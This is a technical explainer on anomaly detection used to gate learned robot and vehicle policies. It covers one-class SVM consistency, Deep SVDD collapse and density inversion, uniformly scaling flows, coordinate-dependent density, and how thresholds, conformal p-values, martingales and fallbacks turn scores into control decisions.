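The *density* at a state is the probability per unit of volume around it. Density level sets, the regions where the density exceeds some value μ, are good targets for a detector because no smaller region contains as much probability. If a detector must accept 95% of familiar states, accepting a level set leaves the least room for anomalies. (Room here means volume. As Ruff and colleagues point out in their review, methods such as the one-class SVM implicitly assume that anomalies are equally likely everywhere.)

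Schölkopf and colleagues had shown that the one-class SVM's region ends up with the share of the data that the user asked for, but that left open whether the region approaches the smallest one with that share. Vert and Vert (2006), in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, proved that thresholding the method's output does recover density level sets as the data grow. They wrote the one-class SVM as a search for a function f that is high on familiar states:

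minimise over f: (1/n) Σ max{0, 1 − f(x_i)} + λ‖f‖².

The constant λ does the work of ν. The norm ‖f‖ depends on the kernel, and as the kernel's width shrinks to zero, ‖f‖² approaches the integral of f(x)² over the whole space. With plenty of data, the problem then splits into a separate small problem at each state x. If ρ(x) is the density there, the best value a = f(x) minimises

ρ(x) · max{0, 1 − a} + λa².

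For a below 1, the slope of this expression is −ρ(x) + 2λa, which is zero at a = ρ(x)/(2λ). If that value exceeds 1, the best choice is a = 1. The output therefore approaches the density divided by 2λ, with a ceiling at 1. If 2λ is 0.2, states with densities of 0.05 and 0.1 get outputs of 0.25 and 0.5, while states with densities of 0.3 and 0.9 both get 1. The detector ranks rare states by density and treats all common states alike, which is roughly how a gate should behave.

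The theorem requires the training states to be independent draws from one distribution, with a density that is bounded and confined to a bounded region. It also has a mild continuity condition. As the data grow, λ must stay fixed and the kernel's width must shrink, though not too fast. An engineer who keeps one width, like the 5 metres per second in the earlier example, loses the guarantee. The level μ must be below 2λ, because the output is flat above that. Independence is the hardest condition to meet with a robot, since ten states logged within one second are nearly copies of each other.

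Convergence can also be very slow. For the smoothest densities that Vert and Vert's rate covers, their bound on the squared error shrinks roughly like n^(−2/(4+3d)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of features in a state. Halving the bound takes 32 times as much data with two features and about 131,000 times as much with ten. These are upper bounds, so the real error may fall faster, but the theorem guarantees little for camera images, which have far more features.

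The guarantee doesn't extend to Deep SVDD because its objective treats regions without data differently. In the one-class SVM, the term λ‖f‖² penalises high outputs everywhere, including where there is no data, so f stays low unless training states raise it. Deep SVDD's objective includes only the training states' average distance from the centre and weight decay, so a network can map an empty region onto the centre without changing that average.

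Ruff and colleagues make this point more generally. An ordinary classifier's loss has one term for normal cases and one for anomalies. Without anomalies, only the first term remains, and the classifier can minimize it by calling everything normal. Another term has to replace the missing one. In SVDD, that term penalizes the ball's radius, which works because the feature map is fixed. When a network can shrink its own outputs, a small radius no longer means a small region of states.

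### How a network collapses

Hypersphere collapse reduces the average distance to zero, its lowest possible value. Ruff and colleagues proved why a design without the training recipe's precautions is vulnerable to collapse.

If all the weights are zero, the network returns the same output c₀ for every state. If training can also move the centre, it can move it to c₀ and bring the whole objective to zero, including weight decay. Fixing the centre prevents this only if the centre is not at c₀. For a ReLU network without bias terms, c₀ is the origin, so the centre must be elsewhere.

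With bias terms, the network can collapse even onto a fixed centre. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a bias b and applies an activation function. If the weights of that layer are zero, its output depends only on b, and the later layers can turn this constant into c. In the simplest case, a single unit that computes wx + b with its centre at 3 collapses when w = 0 and b = 3. (The proof leaves out weight decay, which would charge for the weights of the later layers.)

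Bounded activation functions can let a network create a bias even if it has no bias terms. Suppose one feature of a robot's state is its battery voltage, which is always between 11 and 13. A sigmoid unit that applies a weight of 1 to this voltage returns between 0.99998 and 1 for every state in the log. The next layer can multiply that near-constant output by any weight, which effectively adds a bias. ReLU units are bounded from below, but they can't create a bias this way because their bound is zero, and zero times any weight is zero. Ruff and colleagues therefore recommend ReLU and similar functions.

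The same reasoning applies to constant features, which are easy to miss in robot data. If a feature such as an operating-mode flag has the same non-zero value throughout the log, its weights act as biases. Building the network without bias terms then gives no protection until somebody removes that feature.

### Two penalties against collapse

Banning bias terms restricts the choice of network and may lead to worse features. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (Chong, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) therefore puts the biases back and adds a penalty to the objective. It tests two penalties separately because combining them brought no improvement.

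One penalty adds an extra layer, removed after training, that is trained to predict a set of random binary labels for each training image from the network's output. The labels are redrawn at random at every training step, so there is nothing to learn. The idea is that a real classification task would keep the outputs on the two sides of a decision boundary apart, and a constantly changing random task might keep them apart in many directions.

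The other penalty acts directly on the variance of the outputs. If V is the variance of the outputs within a small batch of training images, averaged over the output's dimensions, the penalty is max{0, t − V}. It is zero while the outputs vary enough and grows as they bunch together. The threshold t starts at 0.1 and falls by a factor of 10 every three passes over the data. Chong and colleagues had also tried a fixed threshold, which prevented collapse but could severely hinder feature learning.

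They started from ResNet-18, an image network that had already been trained on other data, and made anomalies by drawing coloured strokes on ordinary pictures. They also ran the usual CIFAR-10 test, in which one kind of object is normal and the other nine are anomalies. These are the mean AUROCs, in per cent, for the one-class objective:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, one kind against nine | CIFAR-10, thin strokes | VOC2012 photographs, thick strokes | WikiArt paintings, thick strokes |
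|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biases (standard) | 67.9 | 85.7 | 70.2 | 84.0 |
| Biases, no penalty | 67.7 | 85.1 | 76.5 | 83.4 |
| Biases and random labels | 68.6 | 91.3 | 78.8 | 84.2 |
| Biases and variance penalty | 67.6 | 86.0 | 80.8 | 78.5 |

Random labels gave the best result in three of the four columns, though often by less than the variation between runs. The variance penalty helped on photographs and hurt on paintings. Perhaps the most surprising result is in the second row, where a network with biases and no penalty did about as well as the standard one, and better on the photographs, even though the proof shows that it can collapse. Training may not reach a collapsed solution even when one exists.

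Whether the network collapses during training seems to depend a lot on the learning rate. The results above come from a low one. When Chong and colleagues raised it by a factor of 10 or 100, the standard network collapsed despite having no biases, and so did both networks with penalties. The AUROCs they report for those runs come from the best version of each network before it collapsed, which they found using a validation set that contained anomalies. An engineer without anomalies couldn't choose the stopping point that way.

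The mathematics of the penalties suggests why they didn't hold. When the labels are coin flips, the lowest average loss anyone can achieve is log 2, about 0.69, by predicting 50% every time. A collapsed network can do that perfectly well, so the penalty shakes the weights about but doesn't make collapse any less attractive on average. There is also a problem with how the penalties are weighted. Chong and colleagues adjust the weight c_t at every step by the rule

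c_t = 0.9 c_(t−1) + 0.05 × (Deep SVDD loss / penalty).

If the ratio in brackets stays constant, c_t settles at half the ratio, and the weighted penalty settles at half the Deep SVDD loss. As a network approaches collapse, both that loss and the weighted penalty go to zero.

Total collapse is easy to notice because very different states all get the same score. It is harder to notice when the training data leave part of the ball empty. In *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection*, Xiao, Sun and Fan (2023) trained Deep SVDD on a thyroid disease dataset, with two output dimensions so that they could plot the result. The ball around the training data had a large empty region inside it. Deep SVDD would class a patient mapped there as normal, even though no training case was nearby. Xiao, Sun and Fan's method fills such gaps by training the network to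 give its outputs a chosen shape, such as a Gaussian with its tails cut off. A decoder also has to reconstruct the input from those outputs, which keeps the network from discarding information.

### A proof that the ranking can be backwards

A gap in the ball lets some unfamiliar states through. In a *density inversion*, less likely states get lower anomaly scores than more likely ones, so a gate using those scores would be most inclined to let the model act in the least familiar states. Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* that the Deep SVDD loss can be arbitrarily small even when the inversion is almost complete.

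Their data follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, where d is greater than 2. The density is highest at the origin and falls with distance from it. Put the centre at the origin as well, and take a map F whose output has norm

‖F(x)‖ = 1/(α‖x‖)

for some positive number α. One such map is F(x) = x/(α‖x‖²), which keeps the direction of x and inverts its length. States far from the origin land close to the centre, and states near the origin land far away.

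The loss is the average squared norm of the output, which is 1/α² times the average of 1/‖x‖². For standard normal data, ‖x‖² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, and the average of its reciprocal is 1/(d − 2). So the loss is

1/(α²(d − 2)),

which shrinks to zero as α grows, while the ranking stays backwards for every α.

For d = 3 and α = 10, the loss is 1/(100 × 1) = 0.01. A state at distance 1 from the origin scores (1/10)² = 0.01, and a state at distance 10 scores (1/100)² = 0.0001. The distant state's score is 100 times lower, although its density is lower by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹. A robot would almost never reach such a state by accident, but an optimiser searching for low scores might well find it.

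It is unclear how much the example shows about real networks. One difference, which turns out not to matter much, is that the map is discontinuous. Abu Zaid and colleagues set F to zero at the origin, while states right next to the origin have enormous outputs, and no ReLU network can make such a jump. Replacing ‖x‖² in the formula for F with 0.01 whenever ‖x‖ is below 0.1 makes the map continuous and slightly lowers the loss. The new map differs from the old one on only about 0.03% of the data, and outside the ball of radius 0.1 the ranking is as backwards as before.

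The proof also leaves out weight decay. Abu Zaid and colleagues reply that complex networks can presumably approximate such solutions, and that penalising the one parameter of a toy formula would be misleading. They add that the example is easy to adjust so that the loss stays arbitrarily small with weight decay on its parameters. The last claim is correct, because if the norm is written as β/‖x‖ with β = 1/α, both the loss and the penalty on β² vanish as β shrinks.

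A more serious limitation is that the inverted map's loss is small mainly because its outputs are small. In three dimensions, the map x/10 ranks all states correctly and has a loss of 0.03. The map x/20 also ranks them correctly, and its loss of 0.0075 is lower than the inverted map's. When the centre is at the origin, any map can reach a tiny loss if its output is shrunk enough. So the proof shows that a low loss is no evidence of a correct ranking, but not that training favours an incorrect one.

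Ruff and colleagues' precautions rule out this inversion. Doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, so scaling up the input can't shrink the output. But the precautions can cause another inversion. Such a network always maps the origin to the origin, and the centre c has to be somewhere else, so the state at the origin always gets a score of ‖c‖², however common it is. Engineers often subtract the average from each feature before training, which puts the average state at the origin.

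The one-dimensional case can be solved exactly. Suppose the data follow a standard normal distribution and the centre is at 1. A bias-free ReLU network with a single input can only compute a multiple of |x| on each side of zero. On both sides, the multiple that minimises the loss is the average of |x| divided by the average of x², or about 0.8, so the score is (0.8|x| − 1)². The most common state, x = 0, gets a score of 1. A state at 2.4, where the density is about 18 times lower, gets 0.84, and a state at 1.25 gets zero. Leaving out weight decay, no such network has a lower loss, so longer training wouldn't help.

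### Making the stretching uniform

Abu Zaid and colleagues propose a repair that rules out both collapse and inversion. It uses a *normalizing flow*, a network that maps states one-to-one onto a space of the same dimension, where the data should follow some simple distribution. Since the map φ is invertible, the density that the flow assigns to a state follows from a standard formula,

p(x) = |det J(x)| · p_B(φ(x)).

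Here p_B is the density of the simple distribution, and J(x) is the matrix of φ's derivatives at x. The absolute determinant |det J(x)| is the factor by which φ scales small volumes around x. This factor varies with x in most flows, but in a *uniformly scaling flow* it is a constant κ.

Let the simple distribution be a Gaussian around c with variance ½ in every direction. Its density is proportional to exp(−‖z − c‖²). Maximum likelihood training chooses the weights that make the training data as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average of −ln p(x). Substituting the Gaussian into the formula gives

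−ln p(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖² − ln κ + a constant.

The first term, averaged over the training data, is the Deep SVDD loss. The second, −ln κ, replaces weight decay and penalises collapse. If the network maps all inputs close to the centre, κ approaches zero and −ln κ grows without limit.

For example, with one-dimensional data of mean 0 and variance 1 and the map φ(x) = ax with its centre at 0, the Deep SVDD loss alone is a². This is lowest at a = 0, where the map sends every state to the centre. With the new term, the loss is a² − ln a, which is 1 at a = 1, about 2.3 at a = 0.1 and about 4.6 at a = 0.01. Its minimum is at a = 1/√2, where the outputs have a variance of ½, matching the chosen Gaussian.

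Inversion is impossible for a similar reason. Since κ is the same for all states, p(x) is lower than p(y) exactly when φ(x) is farther from the centre than φ(y). The squared distance therefore ranks states by density, which Deep SVDD does not guarantee. Here p is the density the flow has learned, so the ranking is only as accurate as the fit, and a flow trained on too little data will rank states by the wrong density.

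Building such a flow takes some care, because an ordinary network is neither invertible nor uniform. Abu Zaid and colleagues use *additive coupling layers*. Each layer splits its input into two parts u and v, leaves u alone, and adds some function of u to v. To undo the step, one computes the same function of u and subtracts it. The function can be any neural network at all. The step slides points sideways, by an amount that depends on u, the way one can push a deck of cards askew, and volumes don't change. Invertible linear layers then provide whatever overall stretching the data call for. (Most flows for anomaly detection use affine coupling layers, which also multiply v by a function of u. This makes each layer more flexible, but the stretching is no longer uniform.)

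Training can also fail in the opposite direction, because a larger κ lowers the loss. Flows sometimes increase their determinants until the high-density part of the Gaussian corresponds to only a tiny part of the data's range. Abu Zaid and colleagues add a penalty that keeps κ near a moderate value.

Checking the ranking requires data whose true density is known, so the test used synthetic data drawn from an equal mixture of two Gaussians. One was a standard Gaussian centred at (1, …, 1). The other was centred at (−1, …, −1), with a variance of 5 in half of its directions and ½ in the rest. This uneven shape encourages a flow to stretch different regions by different amounts, which should put a uniformly scaling flow at a disadvantage. Deep SVDD, an ordinary flow and a uniformly scaling flow were trained in 2, 8, 32 and 128 dimensions, with ten rounds of tuning each, and every state's distance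 from the centre was compared with its true density.

The uniformly scaling flow was the only model whose distances rose consistently as density fell in all four settings. The ordinary flow showed the same relationship at first but lost it at 128 dimensions, where two of its training runs also failed. Deep SVDD's distances looked almost random in two dimensions and broke up into separate clusters as the dimension grew.

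The ordinary flow's density estimates remained about as accurate as those of its rival. Its distances go wrong because the stretching factor holds part of the information about density, so the full likelihood is a better score for states when using an ordinary flow. Abu Zaid and colleagues picked the version of Deep SVDD with the lowest loss on held-out data, as an engineer with no anomalies to test on would have to. Because the loss indicates so little about the ranking, this may have favoured versions closer to collapse. The test still fairly represents what an engineer would get, at least on artificial data of this kind.

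The drawback of this repair is that a flow's output must have as many dimensions as its input, whereas Deep SVDD can compress an image to 128 numbers. This isn't a problem for a vector of joint angles. Abu Zaid and colleagues handle camera images by compressing them with a separate encoder and applying the flow to the result, but then the guarantee covers only the compressed version. If the encoder maps a strange image to the same numbers as a familiar one, the flow can't tell them apart.

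### Density depends on the coordinates

All of this assumes that low density is the right definition of an anomaly. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that it isn't, even when the true density is known exactly. Researchers already knew that flows trained on one set of photographs often assign a higher likelihood to images from a completely different set, but they had mostly blamed imperfect models.

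Le Lan and Dinh object that density depends on how the data are represented. If a vehicle's log contains speeds spread evenly between 0 and 10 metres per second, the density is 0.1 at every speed, so none looks more unusual than any other. If the log instead records the square of the speed, which is proportional to kinetic energy, the density at speed v becomes 0.1/(2v), because squaring spreads the high speeds farther apart. The density is then 0.05 at 1 metre per second and 0.005 at 10, so the higher speed looks ten times as rare, even though the two logs contain the same information.

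As with flows, an invertible change of coordinates divides the density at each point by the local stretching factor. A change of units, say from degrees to radians, divides the density by the same factor everywhere, so the ranking of points stays the same. Nonlinear changes can reorder the ranking almost arbitrarily. In one dimension, replacing each value by the fraction of the data below it makes the density exactly 1 everywhere, so density no longer singles out any point as an anomaly. A similar construction works in any number of dimensions, provided the density is positive throughout a convex region.

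Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, an invertible change of coordinates can make the density at every point equal that score. Their construction alters a single coordinate, stretching it where the density should be lower and squeezing it where the density should be higher. An adversary could therefore choose the ranking, and make even a perfect density model flag a chosen group of ordinary states.

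Requiring the transformed data to follow a well-known distribution doesn't help either. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution the same. One way is to change coordinates so that the data are uniform, then rotate a small disc that contains the two points on opposite sides of its centre. The points trade places, and the rotation fades to nothing at the disc's edge. The data stay uniform, so undoing the first change of coordinates restores the original distribution with the two points swapped. A flow could therefore make the data exactly Gaussian and still put the outlier near the centre. Uniform scaling rules this out, because dividing every density by the same number can't change their order, but the order it preserves is the one in the original coordinates. Squaring speeds, for example,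 lowers the density of high speeds relative to low ones, so if the log records squared speeds, a uniformly scaling flow will make high speeds look rarer than they are.

These constructions are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely tamper with their inputs to defeat a detector. But more ordinary changes of coordinates matter too. In the usual coordinates, a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions has its highest density at the origin. In terms of distance and direction, its density at the origin is zero and the most likely distance is √99, about 9.9. The second description better reflects where samples fall, since nearly all of them lie about 10 from the origin. This is a partial defence of the bias-free Deep SVDD network. With 100 features instead of one, its ideal score is lowest at a distance of about 10, so it is reasonable for the network to score the origin as more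 anomalous. Some researchers flag states whose density is unusually far above or below the average, but that test also depends on the coordinates.

Le Lan and Dinh also made an image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them shades of black spread over a fairly large range of colour values. About one pixel in a thousand is white, and the whites fall within a range a thousand times smaller, so white has the same density as black. A person would immediately pick out the white pixels as the odd ones, but a perfect density model would flag only one particular dark grey, which is hard to distinguish from the black.

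One solution is to divide the density by a second density, a *background* distribution that describes where anomalies might come from. A change of coordinates divides both by the same stretching factor, so the ratio stays the same. If the vehicle's background distribution is uniform between 0 and 20 metres per second, the ratio for every logged speed is 0.1/0.05 = 2, and squaring the speeds leaves it at 2. However, somebody has to choose the background, which means guessing what anomalies look like. Using plain density also involves a guess, because it amounts to assuming a background that is uniform in whatever coordinates the sensors use, the same assumption that Ruff and colleagues found in the one-class SVM.

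The objection is weaker for states that could never have occurred in the training data, because their density is zero and stays zero under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh exclude this case by assuming a positive density everywhere, partly because a little sensor noise makes almost any state possible. Learned density models also assign some probability to every input, so in practice an impossible state and a merely rare one both get small positive densities, and which of the two is lower depends on the coordinates.

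## How an anomaly score becomes a decision

A Deep SVDD score is a squared distance in a space that the network has learned, so a score of 0.4 may be ordinary for one network and extreme for another. To build a gate, an engineer has to choose the detector's inputs, score familiar states that the detector didn't train on, set a threshold from those scores, pick a fallback, and decide when the model gets control back.

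### The detector's input

The detector can use either the model's raw input state or the model's internal features, which are the numbers that one of its later layers computes from the state. Römer, Kobras and colleagues chose features in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025). Their detector is a network trained to imitate another network with fixed random weights, and the imitation error is the score. Their reasons for choosing features would also apply to Deep SVDD. Unusual features predict failure better than unusual pixels, and the detector can learn from a small dataset because the policy has already learned to process images.

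However, a model's features may leave out whatever the model never needed. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied a video-game agent that had trained on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. The agent's features seem not to represent the coin, so a detector that uses them can't pick up a change in the coin's position. Raw images do contain the coin, but only in a few pixels, which a change of background can easily outweigh.

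Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, added a third candidate, the probabilities the agent assigns to its possible actions, and tried all seven combinations of the three. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) describes running separate monitors on different sets of features, which helps an engineer work out what has changed. But each extra monitor can add false alarms. Three monitors that each flag 1% of familiar states can together flag up to 3%.

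### Percentile thresholds and their false alarms

The simplest threshold is a high percentile of the scores of familiar states, such as the 99th, which rejects the highest-scoring 1% of them. Trinh and colleagues took their percentiles from the training data, but held-out states are safer, because training pulls the detector's own data toward the centre, which lowers its scores. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a Deep SVDD detector on 8,160 simulated camera images and calibrated it on another 2,040 collected under the same conditions. About 20 of those 2,040 would score above a 99th-percentile threshold.

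A 99th-percentile threshold flags about 1% of familiar states, which can mean several false alarms in a single run. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second makes 500 in 25 seconds, so if all 500 states are familiar, it gets about 5 false alarms on average. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. To reduce that to 5%, the false alarm rate per step would have to be about 0.01%. Setting a threshold for so low a rate takes nearly 10,000 held-out states, because with fewer, even the highest held-out score is too low to use as the threshold.

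Successive steps aren't independent, so false alarms come in bunches. This changes the second figure but leaves the average at 5 per episode. If false alarms always came in runs of 50, there would be one run in every ten episodes, and the other nine episodes would have no false alarms. The false-alarm rate per step is therefore a poor predictor of how often a robot will be interrupted.

Using a percentile also assumes that the familiar states really are familiar. For logs that contain some unlabelled anomalies, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Deep One-Class Classification with Adaptive Threshold based on Training Dynamics*, look for a natural gap between normal and abnormal states instead. They rank all the training states by Deep SVDD score after each pass over the data. The ranks keep shifting even after training has settled, but few states should move between the normal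 and abnormal groups. For each possible cut, they count the states that crossed it since the last pass and divide by the number of states below the cut times the number above. They choose the cut with the lowest result. Among 1,000 states, 5 crossings at a cut with 10 states above it give 5/9,900, or 0.0005, while 20 crossings at a cut with 100 above it give 20/90,000, or 0.0002, so the second cut is better. Without the division, they would nearly always choose a cut at one of the extreme ends. Kim and colleagues use the chosen cut to clean the training data for the next pass. Because the ranks keep shifting, a gate's threshold applies to only one set of weights and has to be set again after any further training.

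### Thresholds that take missed detections into account

Setting the threshold at a percentile fixes the rate of false alarms but doesn't account for the harm a missed detection causes. Danesh and colleagues instead choose the threshold by simulating the deployment. They let a deliberately weakened agent ask the original agent for help, try a threshold at every tenth percentile of the scores, and keep the one that earns the most reward. This weighs the benefit of help against its drawbacks, provided that the simulation resembles the real deployment. However, they try no threshold between the 90th percentile and the maximum, where it would need to be to keep false alarms rare.

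*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), which concerns electricity networks, limits the misses directly. Its procedure collects held-out states where the learned policy does markedly worse than a reference policy, then sets the threshold low enough that all but a chosen fraction of them trigger the fallback. With 200 such states and an allowance of 5%, the 10 lowest-scoring states fall below the threshold and the other 190 trigger the fallback. The score in that system is the model's uncertainty, but the rule would work with any score. The rule doesn't limit false alarms, so if half of all harmless states also score above the threshold, the fallback will be in control half the time. It also requires examples of states where the model fails, which the builder of a one-class detector usually lacks.

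### Conformal p-values

A *conformal p-value* is, roughly, the share of held-out familiar states that look at least as strange as the new one. If d is the new state's anomaly score and there are n held-out states,

p = (1 + number of held-out states with a score of at least d) / (n + 1).

If 9 of 999 held-out states score at least as high as the new state, the new state's p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01. The gate rejects a state when its p-value is at or below a chosen level.

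The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the states is equally probable. If the new state is exchangeable with the 999 held-out ones, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so its chance of being among the ten strangest is at most 1%. This holds for any data distribution and any quality of detector. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so even a collapsed network satisfies it. Such a network gives every state the same score, which makes every p-value 1, and the gate never raises an alarm.

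A p-value gate thus sets the same kind of threshold as a percentile gate, with a small correction. The added 1, which counts the new state itself, makes the false alarm rate provable. Cai and Koutsoukos leave it out and divide by n, so a state stranger than every held-out one gets a p-value of zero. With 99 held-out states, 1% of familiar states get a zero, so even a gate that rejects only zeros has a 1% false alarm rate.

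Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that the guarantee is an average over all possible held-out sets. For a gate that rejects at 5%, the true false alarm rate varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points for sets of 99 states and 0.7 for sets of 999. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for, say, 95% of held-out sets, though a gate that uses them misses more real anomalies.

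An unlucky held-out set also distorts all the p-values that depend on it in the same direction. This matters when an engineer combines them into one test with Fisher's method, a standard technique that assumes the p-values are independent. Bates and colleagues proved that with a large held-out set and three times as many new states, a Fisher test with a nominal error rate of 5% raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time.

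### Why successive states break the guarantee

The frames of a drive aren't exchangeable, because shuffling them produces a sequence that no camera would record. Their scores are also correlated. If a vehicle's log includes a few tunnels, a new tunnel is familiar but rare, and every frame inside it may get a small p-value. A gate that treats those frames as hundreds of independent pieces of evidence will greatly overstate the evidence that the tunnel is unfamiliar.

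One solution is to calibrate on whole runs. Römer and colleagues describe a rule that records the highest score in each successful run and sets the threshold from those maxima. If new successful runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones, the chance of any false alarm during a run stays below a chosen level, however strongly the scores within the run depend on each other. The drawback is that each run counts as only one observation. With 50 runs, a threshold at the second-highest maximum limits the chance of a false alarm in a new successful run to 2 in 51, or 3.9%. With 10 runs, the number Römer and colleagues had for each real robot task, no finite threshold can guarantee a chance below 1 in 11.

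A constant threshold is wasteful if scores naturally rise during a task. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) and *SAFE* (2025) both use a threshold that varies with time, equal to the average score of successful runs at each step plus a margin. The margin is wide enough to keep the desired share of runs below the threshold from start to finish. It is tempting to take a separate percentile at each step instead, but that brings back the problem of many chances for a false alarm. Römer and colleagues compared the three rules, averaging over nominal false alarm rates from 1% to 10%:

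| Threshold | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, from each run's maximum | 13% | 59% |
| Average plus margin | 16% | 72% |
| Separate percentile at each step | 35% | 91% |

Their alarm also required the policy's actions to be unusually uncertain, so these results aren't for a familiarity score alone. Even the two rules with a guarantee flagged more successful runs than the nominal rates allow. A likely reason is that many test runs took place under altered conditions, such as blocks of a new size, where the policy still succeeded. Those runs aren't exchangeable with the calibration runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges the same problem for robots that face new tasks, and relies on the observation that successful runs have similar scores on old and new tasks.

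### Accumulating evidence with a martingale

A reflection on the lens may explain a single strange frame, but probably not twenty in a row. A *martingale* turns a sequence of p-values into a running total of evidence. *Betting on Moments* (2026) describes a gambler who bets against the p-values. When the states are familiar and exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no betting strategy has an expected profit. If the gambler bets on small p-values and wins a large amount, that is evidence that the states are no longer familiar.

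The gambler starts with a capital of 1. In one common scheme, each p-value multiplies the capital by εp^(ε−1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1. When ε is ½, the factor is 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and 1 halves it. The factor averages exactly 1 over evenly spread p-values, so the game is fair.

*Ville's inequality* bounds the chance of *ever* reaching a capital of 20 in a fair game, starting from 1, at 1 in 20. If the gambler stops on reaching 20, the expected capital is still at most 1, so 20 times the probability of reaching 20 can't exceed 1. An alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of going off falsely, no matter how long the robot runs, whereas a percentile gate will raise false alarms repeatedly. Two p-values of 0.01 at the very start are enough to trigger the alarm at 20, since each multiplies the capital by 5, bringing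 it to 25.

The alarm is much slower after a long quiet period. On familiar states the gambler typically loses about 18% of the capital per step, because small losses are common and large wins are rare. After 100 steps the capital is around four billionths, and it takes 14 p-values of 0.01 in a row to reach 20. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews variants that react faster, such as a version of the CUSUM procedure, which in effect starts the bet at whichever past moment looks best in hindsight. With such variants, false alarms will eventually happen, and the guarantee limits how often.

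Cai and Koutsoukos apply the idea to Deep SVDD. They found that the capital would grow without end on successive camera images, even familiar ones, so they compute it from only the last 5, 10 or 20 p-values. They also average over all values of ε instead of choosing one. They justify the short window by arguing that a camera takes pictures much faster than the scene changes, so images within the window differ mainly by noise and are close to exchangeable with each other. That is reasonable, but it doesn't make them exchangeable with the held-out images, and in a tunnel all the p-values in the window can be small at once. They concede that the p-values may be neither independent nor evenly spread, and in their emergency braking simulation they chose the alarm level by trial instead of from Ville's inequality. Under their formula, an image stranger than every held-out image has a p-value of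 zero, which makes the capital infinite unless the software sets a minimum p-value.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured how much dependence between scores can increase false alarms. They monitored the errors of models that forecast 96 steps ahead, so two successive scores shared 95 of their 96 terms. In simulations where nothing went wrong, a martingale with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% raised an alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when the scores were independent, and in 58 or 59 of 60 when they overlapped. Using only every 96th score restored the guarantee. A familiarity detector that takes a stack of recent frames as input has the same kind of overlap. But spacing scores out slows monitoring. At 20 frames a second, using every 96th frame means one score every 4.8 seconds.

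### The fallback and the return of control

A good fallback doesn't share the model's weakness. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) describe a simulated car that steered into a wall in heavy rain. Its steering network received only camera images and had never trained on heavy rain. They point out that if the car had identified rain as the problem, it could have switched to a controller that uses radar or lidar.

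Engineers used this arrangement long before learned detectors existed. The *Simplex* architecture pairs an advanced but unverified controller with a certified backup, which takes over when a monitor predicts a loss of safety (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026, *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*). *Shielding* blocks or replaces individual actions that would violate a formal safety rule. Malaniya and colleagues' own method switches between a learned policy and a fallback according to the policy's value estimate. They prove that, under stated assumptions, if the fallback always reaches a goal region and stays there, the combination does too. This guarantee comes entirely from the fallback and extends no further than the fallback's own. It covers reaching the goal but not avoiding collisions on the way.

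The gate also needs a rule for handing control back to the model. With a single threshold of 2, scores of 2.1, 1.9, 2.2 and 1.8 would switch the controller at every step. *LazyDAgger* (2021), a method for robots that learn from a human supervisor, uses two thresholds. The supervisor takes over when the difference between the robot's action and the supervisor's rises above the upper threshold, and the robot resumes only when the difference falls below the lower one. The same rule can be applied to an anomaly score. In the example above, if the model resumed only when the score fell below 1, the fallback would stay in control for all four steps. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) also uses separate thresholds for each direction and tunes them to a set limit on how often control switches.

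A lower return threshold can also leave the robot stuck, because the fallback affects which states come next. If the fallback stops the vehicle on a motorway, and the training data contain no examples of this, the score stays high and the learned model never regains control. Danesh and colleagues note more generally that an expert's interventions lead to situations the agent never met while it trained alone.

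### Soft gates

A *hard gate* uses either the prediction or the fallback. A *soft gate* mixes them in proportions that depend on the score. If f(s) is the model's prediction in state s and b is a default value, the output is

w(s)f(s) + (1 − w(s))b, with w(s) = 1/(1 + exp((d − q)/t)).

Here d is the anomaly score, q is the midpoint, where prediction and default count equally, and t is the softness. Take a prediction of 9, a default of 0, a midpoint of 2 and a softness of 0.5. At a score of 1, the weight is 0.88 and the output is 7.93. At a score of 4, the weight is 0.018 and the output is 0.16. The softness determines how abrupt the change is:

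| Anomaly score | t = 0.1 | t = 0.5 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 7.93 | 5.60 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 2.42 |

As t approaches zero, the soft gate becomes a hard gate with its threshold at q. An engineer can set both q and t from held-out scores. For example, q could be the 99th percentile, with t chosen to give a weight of 0.95 at the 95th percentile. If the 99th percentile is 2 and the 95th is 1, t is 1/ln 19, or about 0.34.

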